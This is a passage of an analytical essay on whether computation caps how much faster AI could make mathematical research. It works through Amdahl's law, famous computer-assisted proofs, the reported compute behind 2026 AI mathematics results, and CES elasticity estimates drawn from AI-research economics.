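### What a thousandfold more computing buys

Long searches have a different problem, because their total work can grow exponentially. Each extra bit in the cipher key doubles the number of keys. If each further case of a mathematical question also doubles the work, a thousand times as much computing is enough for only about ten more cases, because 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. In general, if each case multiplies the work by g, C times as much computing is enough for log C / log g more cases.

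| Growth in work per further case | Extra cases from 1,000 times the computing | Extra cases from 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 72.5 | 145.0 |
| 2 times | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 times | 4.3 | 8.6 |

The ceiling falls just as quickly. Suppose calculation takes 1% of the time on one case, so the ceiling is 100, and the next cases need the same amount of thinking. Ten cases later, on the same machines, calculation takes 91% of the time and the ceiling is 1.1.

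Reducing the growth factor helps far more than buying machines. Suppose each case takes twice as much work as the last, and a mathematician has enough computing power to reach case 50. With a method that multiplies the work by 1.5 instead, the same computing power reaches case 85. The old method would need 2 to the power 35, or about 34 billion, times as much computing to get that far. So even an idea that leaves the problem exponential can help more than any plausible increase in computing power.

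### Predicting less than everything

A rough forecast is sometimes enough, and it may take little computation even when an exact one takes a lot. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tried to make such forecasts for the 256 elementary cellular automata, which include rules 30 and 150. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with one larger cell, and looked for a rule that the larger cells obeyed. They accepted a new rule only if, for every starting row, running the old rule for N steps and then grouping gave the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule for one step.

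Coarse-graining has worked for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 146, for example, looks random. But if we group its cells in threes and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily. Someone who cares only about the decay of large black regions can run rule 128 and ignore the small-scale disorder.

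However, nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible. As far as the two physicists knew, rule 110 was the only elementary rule with such a proof. They simplified it by grouping its cells into blocks of five and counting a block as black only if it had the pattern white-black-white-black-white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every block is white after one step, and the simplified rule is rule 0, which turns every cell white. The forecast is correct, but the only thing it predicts is that one pattern will not appear, and the physicists added "however trivial" when they called rule 110 predictable.

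The proof for rule 110 is also limited because it relies on universality, meaning that rule 110 can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Wolfram points out in his 2019 essay that universality does not tell us how long a particular result takes from a particular starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), calls the definition of irreducibility "somewhat loose" and uses undecidability instead. A process is undecidable if no algorithm is guaranteed to answer certain questions about it in a finite time. Checking a finite list of cases always ends, so undecidability can't show that the checking must take long.

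The result shows that a process can be hard to predict in full but easy to predict in part. It does not provide a shortcut to the full answer, which is often what a mathematician wants. For example, in the six-group version of the number-sorting puzzle, the known lower bound of 536 shows that the answer is more than 500 but doesn't give the exact answer.

In 2004 the two physicists didn't know whether they had failed to simplify 16 rules, including rule 30, because of limited computing power or something deeper. Any failure to find a shortcut raises the same question. By 2006 they suspected computing power, and argued that almost all cellular automata simplify at a large enough scale. Their search for simplifications that give another elementary rule had to stop at blocks of four cells, because the number of possible groupings for blocks of N cells is about 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is 65,536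 for blocks of four and 4.3 billion for blocks of five.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a better algorithm to carry out a search that had seemed to need an impossible amount of computing. They reached blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop. Trying every grouping for that size at a thousand a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Their program builds up a grouping piece by piece and drops it as soon as it breaks the rule, as a SAT solver does. They found 56 new simplifications, all with blocks of five or six.

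### How often "irreducible" means "not yet reduced"

For the calculations that mathematicians actually run, irreducibility is nearly always unproven. Nobody has proved that the five-group puzzle needs anywhere near 14 years of processor time. Even a proof that it has no short resolution proof would not rule out a short argument of another kind. There is more evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut, since Wolfram has looked for one for decades, including with statistical tests and neural networks. But repeated failure to find a shortcut is evidence only about the methods people have tried.

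A ceiling calculated from such a share is therefore provisional. It also depends on the speed of thinking, which Amdahl's law treats as independent of it, because looking for a shorter calculation takes thought. An AI mathematician that thinks a thousand times faster can also search for shortcuts a thousand times faster. It may still find none, either because none exists or because finding one is harder than running the calculation.

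## How much of mathematical research is computation

The 5% in the earlier examples was invented, and nobody seems to have measured the actual computational share for mathematics as a whole. The best evidence comes from a few famous proofs with known machine times, and from the open problems that AI systems settled in 2026, for which the developers reported hours, tokens or dollars. These figures measure different shares, and neither group of problems is representative of mathematics.

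### Proofs that rested on heavy calculation

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. The table lists this proof and some later ones with calculations too long to do by hand.

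| Result | Year | Machine time | Size of the record | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours are enough for any map | 1976 | About 1,200 hours | About 140 pages, plus 400 on microfiche | Found the list of unavoidable arrangements |
| No projective plane of order 10 exists | 1989 | About 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer | No record that others can check | Used coding theory to find patterns that any such plane must contain |
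| Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres | 1998 | About 100,000 optimisation problems | About 250 pages and 3 gigabytes of programs and data | Reduced all packings to about 5,000 configurations |
| Formal check of Kepler's conjecture | 2014 | About 5,000 core-hours | A proof that software checks step by step | Rewrote the whole argument in formal language |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 2016 | 35,000 core-hours to solve, 16,000 to verify | 200 terabytes | Translated the question into logic and chose how to split it |
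| Schur number five | 2017 | Over 14 processor-years, about 123,000 core-hours | 2 petabytes | The same, with a better way of splitting |
| Empty hexagon in every 30 points | 2024 | About 17,300 core-hours | Over 300,000 pieces, each solved separately | Found a compact translation into logic |
| Fifth busy beaver number | 2024 | Under a day on one computer to recheck | A formal proof covering about 181 million machines | Wrote programs that prove machines never stop, and handled the hardest few individually |

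A projective plane of order 10 would be a set of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and any two lines meeting in exactly one point. The empty hexagon result says that among any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line, some six form the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The fifth busy beaver number, 47,176,870, is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with five states can take from a blank tape before it stops.

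Computer hours from different decades aren't comparable. The Cray could do at most about 160 million arithmetic operations a second, and a single core today can do billions. The 1,200-hour computation of 1976 would be a small job now.

Calculation took a small share of the elapsed time even for these proofs. Appel and Haken worked together on the problem for about four years. Their 1,200 hours of computing amount to 50 days of continuous running, or 3.4% of that period, so speeding up everything except the calculation could have made the project at most about 29 times faster. The formal check of Kepler's conjecture took more than eleven years. Its 5,000 core-hours amount to less than a week on 32 cores, or about 0.15% of the project, which puts the same limit at more than 600 times.

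Both percentages count only the final calculation. Including earlier runs that failed or exposed bugs would raise them, but nobody seems to have published a full account of those runs. Writing and debugging the programs took people far longer than running them, but that work is thinking, so AI can speed it up.

Clement Lam's search for a projective plane of order 10 shows how much the computational share depends on access to machines. The search needed 2,000 hours on a Cray, or 83 days if run continuously. But it ran only when the Cray had no more urgent work, so it took about two years. Even if Lam and his colleagues had thought infinitely fast, they would still have waited two years unless the job had a higher priority.

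The three SAT searches in the table (Pythagorean triples, Schur number five and the empty hexagon) used the most core-hours, but they depended much less on any one machine because they split well among processors.

### How common such proofs are

The table can't show how often mathematicians need calculations like these, because these proofs became famous partly for their size. No survey seems to have measured how many working hours mathematicians spend waiting for programs. The database swMATH links mathematical papers to the software they cite, but a citation doesn't show how long the program ran. Computing centres record hours by project, but their records mix simulations with proofs and omit programs that mathematicians run on their own laptops.

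*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,924 apparently open conjectures from recent preprints. Most came from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry, although four other categories, including the analysis of differential equations, produced more papers than either number theory or algebraic geometry. In combinatorics and number theory, people can often test a statement on small cases by computer, which probably helps them make conjectures. So calculation may have a larger role in the problems that mathematicians write down as conjectures than in the rest of their work.

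This kind of calculation is mostly exploratory. A number theorist might compute a table overnight, notice a pattern, and then prove it without mentioning the table in the paper. Estimates based on published proofs, including those below for AI systems, therefore leave out this computation.

### What the AI results of 2026 took

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its next model found the arguments. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model. This seems to be the total for all ten, but Willison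 (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read it as the cost of each, so the estimate per problem is either about $200 or about $2,000. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the Lean repository's metadata give an elapsed time of one week, which may cover only the formalisation.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and that Lean formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem.

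A reader who sees only the 88-hour figure might underestimate how much people steered this work. OpenAI first set its system on every open Millennium Prize problem (famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers million-dollar prizes) and on a few others. Nearly 100 agents then solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

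Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

The token count is weak evidence of how much time the agents spent on calculation. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second. Language models often write at several tens of tokens a second, so the agents would not have spent nearly all their time waiting for programs to finish. This estimate is rough because the number of agents changed over the 88 hours and agents can write while a calculation runs. It makes a calculation share of 95% unlikely, but it is consistent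 with any share from 1% to 30%.

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. According to the repository, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute per result. The best-known exceptions are a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute those two proofs took.

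In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They guess very roughly that three hours of Pro compute uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000.

Counts of the results with Lean proofs differ. Leech and colleagues give 42% of the families, or about 156, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives the same percentage for the main results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) uses 96 Lean projects from OpenAI. In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Xie examined 38 prominent families and at first labelled the headline results of 19 as formalised. The counts differ partly because people count different things. In some families the Lean code covers only a companion result, and Xie found some formalisations missing from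 OpenAI's catalogue.

Some of the proofs contained errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, leaving 719. It also revised fourteen others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool that found a serious mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions still held after revision. The figures below assume that most of the results hold, since a speed-up measured on a wrong proof is meaningless.

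### How calculation compares with these costs

The reported costs cover tokens, or compute for the model, and don't show how much processor time the models' searches used. A given calculation's share of total spending depends on how much the thinking costs, and core-hours are cheap. At 4 cents each, a plausible price for rented machines, the 51,000 core-hours of the Pythagorean triples problem would cost about $2,000, as much as OpenAI's entire token estimate in August. The 123,000 core-hours for Schur number five would cost about $4,900. The table shows what share of total spending a calculation of that size would be if added to each kind of AI project.

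| Thinking cost | Basis for the figure | Share of spending on a $4,900 calculation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Low guess for one October result | 98% |
| $1,000 | High guess for one October result | 83% |
| $2,000 | Higher reading of the August cost, per problem | 71% |
| $6.5 million | Navier–Stokes at public token prices | 0.08% |

The same search would add almost nothing to the cost of the Navier–Stokes project but would be the main expense for a typical October result. As thinking gets cheaper, more projects will resemble the October ones. A mathematician with a fixed budget and cheap AI help would then spend most of the money on large searches, whose cost had been too small to notice.

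### How many of the AI proofs contain large calculations

Xie's survey is the best evidence on the content of the October proofs, though its purpose was to collect new proof techniques, not to count calculations. At least two of the 38 families use a computer in the final argument. One depends on a heavy numerical calculation to support the claim that there are at most three mutually unbiased bases in six dimensions. These bases are systems of measurement in quantum theory chosen so that the result of one reveals nothing about the result of another. The proof describes every relevant six-by-six matrix by nine angles and one further factor, divides their range into finitely many pieces, and checks each piece in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with margins for rounding that the authors proved by hand. Lean verifies a weaker result in the same family, but not the main claim.

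The second is a proof of the general case of Mahler's conjecture, a lower bound on the product of the volumes of a convex body and its dual. Its calculation is much smaller, using about twenty chosen decimal constants and certificates from SymPy, a computer algebra program.

Two of the 38 projects is about 5%, but two is a minimum count, and Xie chose the sample for the fame of its problems. The 5% is also a share of projects rather than of time spent.

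Several other proofs involve quantities far too large for any computer, so a search was impossible. Two counterexamples in algebra use random choices or searches with parameters such as 2^217 and e^300,000, a number with about 130,000 digits. The proofs show that a suitable object exists without constructing it. The new limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices does not come with an algorithm to run. The proof that five colours are not enough for the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours needs only one graph with seven points, while the previous record depended on a graph with more than a thousand.

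Counterexamples are the results most naturally found by search, and Leech and colleagues count 78 of them among the 372 families, or 21%. That percentage isn't a computational share, because many counterexamples come from pure argument, including the two in algebra. Jenne and colleagues got very different proportions when they asked OpenAI's models to settle 200 randomly chosen conjectures. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Some of the counterexamples were trivial, such as a graph with a single point. These took almost no calculation to find and refuted only the exact wording of the conjecture.

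The finished proofs also don't show any calculations that helped the models find them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could run code, but it hasn't reported how much they ran. In October, OpenAI did not publish the compute time for each problem, although its advisory group of mathematicians had asked for compute costs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

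### Reading the law backwards

Amdahl's law limits the speed-up S to at most 1/s, where s is the share of the work that isn't sped up. It follows that s can't be more than 1/S, so an observed speed-up also gives a maximum share. Suppose an AI system takes 20 hours to solve a problem that would take a person 2,000 hours. Then S is 100, and calculation that didn't speed up would have taken at most 1% of the person's time, because it has to fit within the 20 hours along with any thinking.

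If we also knew the thinking speed-up A, we could find s exactly by rearranging the formula:

s = (1/S − 1/A) / (1 − 1/A)

If S is 100, s is 0.5% when A is 200 and zero when A is 100. Nobody has measured A separately for the 2026 results, so only the upper limit on s is available. The table gives that limit for the two reported times and several guesses about how long a person would have taken.

| Time a person would have needed | Limit on s if AI took 3 hours | Limit on s if AI took 88 hours |
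|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a month) | 1.9% | 55% |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 0.15% | 4.4% |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 0.015% | 0.44% |

If a typical October problem would have taken a specialist a year, the fixed share of time in such problems was at most 0.15%, and the ceiling on speedup is at least 667. That would be strong evidence against a 5% fixed share for this kind of problem, but the inference depends on several conditions.

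Amdahl's law applies to elapsed time, but OpenAI reported three hours of compute. If the model explored ten lines of thought at once, three hours of compute might take 18 minutes. If it waited for programs to run, the elapsed time might be much longer than three hours, because "ChatGPT Pro compute" may not include the processor time for running them.

The limit applies to elapsed hours, not core-hours. A company with enough processors could have run the Pythagorean triples calculation, about two days' work for a cluster, within the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes effort. With about 1,400 cores, it could also have run the search for Schur number five in that time. A mathematician with a laptop would have needed years for either. A short elapsed time shows that a calculation was small or that it split well among many machines, and a calculation of the second kind can still take years for someone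 with few machines.

An AI system may also find a different proof from the one people would have found. If people would have used a month of machine time and the AI system avoided it with a better argument, we can infer from the short time that the calculation was unnecessary, but not how much calculation people would have done. Knowing that it was unnecessary may be more useful for forecasting future speed, since future mathematicians will have the better argument too.

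Averaging speed-ups can also give a wrong limit on the share of calculation. In the earlier example of nine light projects and one heavy one, the ten speed-ups averaged about 90. Under Amdahl's law, that implies a limit of 1.1%, although calculation took 5% of the year. Dividing the total human time by the total AI time instead gives a speed-up of 16.8 and a correct limit of 5.95%. OpenAI's figure of three hours is an average of times, so it could be used correctly with the average human time for the same problems.

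### Years open and years worked

The human time is the least certain part of the calculation. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years, or roughly 790,000 hours. Dividing by 88 gives a speed-up of about 9,000 and a limit of 0.011% on the share. But a problem's age is a poor measure of how long anyone worked on it, because most mathematicians who know a famous problem never attempt it, and most who do soon return to other work. Age can also underestimate the total work. Twenty specialists who each spent a quarter of their time on a problem for 30 years would together have worked 300,000 hours, more than the 263,000 hours in those years.

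A problem may also have been out of reach until recently. OpenAI first said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of its ten August problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. The right starting point for those two problems would be when the ideas were published, and the AI system may have been only months ahead of people already working with them.

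Xie found the same pattern in some of the October manuscripts. The argument on matrix multiplication follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li. The proof about the relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe the motion of charged particles, uses an idea related to 2025 work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, but the paper doesn't mention them. Neither example proves that people would have solved the problem soon, but in both cases the decades the problem had been open were a poor measure of the work that remained.

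The AI times leave out some work too. The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other manuscripts in the release, so the work behind it includes the work on those. People also chose the problems and organised the results. According to Engadget, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

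### The problems that nobody heard about

OpenAI published results for 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, it spent about 32 hours of Pro compute for each published family instead of three. That would lower the apparent speed-up over a human year of 2,000 hours from 667 to 62 and raise the limit on the share from 0.15% to 1.6%. The comparison would still understate the speed-up, because the human time should also include people's failed attempts.

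Another reason the failures matter more is that the published proofs are not enough to determine how many problems needed a long calculation. Suppose 800 of the 4,000 problems needed a calculation of several weeks. With a few hours of compute for each problem, the model could have solved none of them, unless it found a way around the calculation. All the published proofs would then come from the other 3,200 problems. Someone who studied only those proofs would find little calculation and might conclude that it hardly matters, although a fifth of the problems depended on it. The proofs would look the same if none of the problems needed a long calculation and the model had failed for lack of ideas.

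The list of solved problems is also incomplete because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the 9.3% may be lower than the true success rate. Willison pointed out that, for the August results, the company did not say how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. In September, 57% of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's announcement reported no solutions to these except for the related fluid problem.

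To avoid this kind of selection, Jenne and colleagues sampled 200 papers at random, took one conjecture from each, and reported every outcome. The models made up to three attempts at each conjecture, at median costs of $0.97, $0.41 and $1.71 respectively, and left 75 (37.5%) unresolved. Another copy of the same model accepted 84% of the proposed solutions, and no expert checked them.

The 75 unresolved conjectures are a better place to look for calculation than the 372 published families, since low-budget attempts on them may have failed because they need a long search. Someone could give each conjecture to a stronger model with a large processor budget and record thinking time and calculation time separately. That would measure calculation's share of the time on the problems where the ceiling is most likely to matter.

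## The elasticity of substitution between thought and computation

If calculation makes up 5% of mathematical research, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from faster thinking to a factor of 20, but only if each result still needs as much calculation as before. Today a week of machine time often costs less than a month spent looking for an argument that avoids the calculation. If thinking became a hundred times cheaper, looking for the argument would cost less. Economists' standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution production function, therefore uses both the share and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

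### The formula and its symbols

The formula gives output, Y, from an amount of thinking, L, and an amount of calculating, K:

Y = [(1 − s)·L^ρ + s·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Each amount is measured as a multiple of its present level, so L and K are both 1 today. The bracket then adds up to 1, and Y is 1 as well. If AI systems supplied a hundred times as much thinking, L would be 100.

The weight s measures how much calculating matters at the start. If mathematicians did 1% more calculating and no more thinking, output would rise by about s%. When a budget is divided to produce the most output, s is also calculation's share of spending. If the last dollar spent on machines adds more output than the last dollar spent on thinking, moving money to machines raises output until the two gains are equal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prove that at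 that point each input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of it.

The exponent ρ is at most 1 and controls how well one input substitutes for the other. Economists usually convert it to σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the elasticity of substitution. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to calculating, someone who buys both raises the ratio of thinking to calculating by about σ%. If the relative price of thinking halves, a buyer with σ = 0.5 uses 41% more thinking per unit of calculating but spends 29% less on it relative to calculating. At σ = 2, the buyer uses four times as much thinking per unit of calculating and spends twice as much on it relative to calculating. At σ = 0, the ratio stays fixed whatever the prices. The formula assumes σ is the same for every mix of the two inputs, which is why it is called "constant elasticity of substitution", or CES.

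### When only thinking grows

Hold K at 1 and let L rise to A:

Y = [(1 − s)·A^ρ + s]^(1/ρ)

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows and the first term disappears. What remains is the ceiling, s^(1/ρ), which in terms of σ is

ceiling = s^(σ/(σ − 1))

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and A^ρ grows without limit, so there is no ceiling. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit as ρ approaches zero is the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = L^(1−s)·K^s, which has no ceiling either.

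The table uses s = 5%. The last column gives calculation's weight after the change, which is also its new share of spending if the budget is still divided sensibly.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling | Gain at A = 100 | Calculation's weight at A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 20 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 160,000 | 66 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | none | 79 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | none | 91 | 0.5% |

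As thinking gets cheaper, calculation's share of the budget stays at 5% only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. The share rises if σ is below 1 and falls toward zero if σ is above 1.

The ceiling is a poor guide once σ is much above 0.5. At σ = 0.8 the ceiling is 160,000, but thinking would have to grow about 100 million-fold to get halfway there. A hundredfold increase in thinking gives 66 at σ = 0.8 and 79 at σ = 1, a small difference even though σ = 1 has no ceiling. For the same increase, the results at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 differ by a factor of six.

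### Why Amdahl's law appears at σ = 0.5

The row for 0.5 reproduces Amdahl's figures for a 5% share, and the match is exact. With ρ = −1 the formula becomes

Y = 1 / ((1 − s)/L + s/K)

and with L = A and K = 1 this is Amdahl's law. It is tempting to conclude that Amdahl assumed a moderate amount of substitution, but he assumed none. The formula has this shape because, if L and K are speeds, the times for thinking and calculating add up. Each result still needs exactly as much thinking and calculating as it did before.

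Output rises 16.8-fold in this case because the machine runs for 84% of the year instead of 5%, and so does 16.8 times as much calculating. If K stood for the calculating done in a year instead of the machine's speed, the same fixed recipe would have σ = 0, and extra thinking would add nothing. The thirteen mathematicians who shared one busy machine were in that position.

Amdahl's law doesn't imply an elasticity of 0.5 for mathematics. Any estimate also depends on what K measures. If K is the amount of calculation and stays fixed, a 66-fold gain means each result uses a 66th of the calculation it used to, whether because mathematicians found shorter routes or chose other problems.

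### Estimates from AI research

The nearest estimates concern research on AI itself, where the two inputs are researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. They show that this is possible if σ is above 1, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, acceleration would require each improvement to make the next one so much easier that a constant team of human researchers could already set it off, which they consider implausible.

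Their method relies on the price response that defines σ. A firm that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(computing ÷ staff) = σ·ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of σ. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and σ measures how much firms increased their computing per employee in response.

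The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. These years give 25 firm-year observations, although the main regressions report 27. The first version of the model uses total research computing as the second input and gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, which means that thinking and computing are easy to substitute for each other.

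The second version assumes that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the largest models of the day, so the input is the number of such near-frontier experiments a firm can afford. Frontier models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

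| Version of the data | σ, total computing | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local skilled wages used to correct for hidden causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in every version, but 0.89 lies on the other side of 1, the threshold they treat as decisive in their theory. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be on either side. When the share is small, crossing the threshold changes the gain little. With s = 5% and A = 100, the gain is 74 for σ = 0.89 and 79 for σ = 1.

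The data are weak. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages are reconstructed from job postings and websites where people report their pay. The figures for research computing are the coarsest, because Whitfill and Wu took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year.

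The constant ratio especially undermines the second version. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so one of the two inputs has no variation from which to estimate σ. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be badly wrong. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the line fits so closely (R² = 0.98). If the first version were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero.

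Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, though the slopes would not change if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year.

### Whether computing will hold back AI research

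Before there were any estimates for AI research, Epoch AI borrowed one from American manufacturing, where economists had put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch argued that a value this low would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold, but noted that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reconstructed Epoch's argument with the CES formula, giving labour and computing equal weight, and found that progress could become at most about six times faster than today.

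The equal weights matter as much as σ. The table compares his ceilings with those for a 5% weight.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling if s = 50% | Ceiling if s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 1,800 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 3.2 million |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 10 trillion |

An elasticity low enough to stop AI research almost at once would barely limit a field where computation has a small share. So if the speedup of mathematics has a low ceiling, either its σ is well below the manufacturing figure or its computational share is much larger than 5%.

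Davidson thinks the ceiling for AI research is far off too, and puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because most estimates of σ cover only a year or so and estimates over longer periods are higher. He cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms flooded with labour can't use it well at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days instead of decades. In the extreme, they could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so strictly speaking there is no ceiling that thought can't lift. A mathematician with enough patience can likewise do any calculation by hand, but an AI system doing arithmetic in its head is still using a computer, and far less efficiently.

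Another argument is that the economic estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the median. This seems the most relevant point for mathematics, where a better idea can remove the need for a calculation that no number of ordinary assistants could have avoided. But these are the guesses of eight people, and even if they are right, they show only that talent is valuable, which doesn't establish that it can replace computing.

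Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not computing as such, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for those has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. On the other side, Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in a guest post for Epoch's newsletter that the improvements that help most at large scale need the most computing to find and validate. If that is right, small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones in finding those improvements.

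Davidson's remaining arguments rely more on judgement. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, because abundant researchers could do so much by designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. He concludes that σ must be higher than the factory estimates. He adds that AI research has several routes to the same end, so progress stalls only if a shortage of computing blocks all of them. A mathematician who wants any good theorem also has many routes, but someone who needs the exact answer to the six-group number-sorting puzzle may have only one.

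He concludes that computing will probably not block the early stages of an acceleration but could well block the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI developers get a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computing within a year on fixed hardware. He says the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference while research labour grows up to a thousandfold, but under his own formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 10-fold with ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold with ρ = 0.

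Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose σ. To tell whether AI progress is now feeding itself, they argue, it is enough to know how much research effort rises when AI systems become slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their rough calibration, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, so each point would have to add about 15% to research effort for progress to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after the index had risen 16 points, which is 9% a point and probably an overestimate. So AI progress did not sustain itself over that period, though the effect per point seems to be growing.

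Their approach works for the present, but it can't show what happens after a hundredfold increase in thinking, because σ determines how fast the effect weakens as computing becomes scarce. They do report some evidence about σ, OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If an input's share of spending rises as it gets cheaper, σ is above 1. But the share started very small, the AI systems improved as well as getting cheaper, and the figure leaves out salaries, so it can't settle whether σ is above 1.

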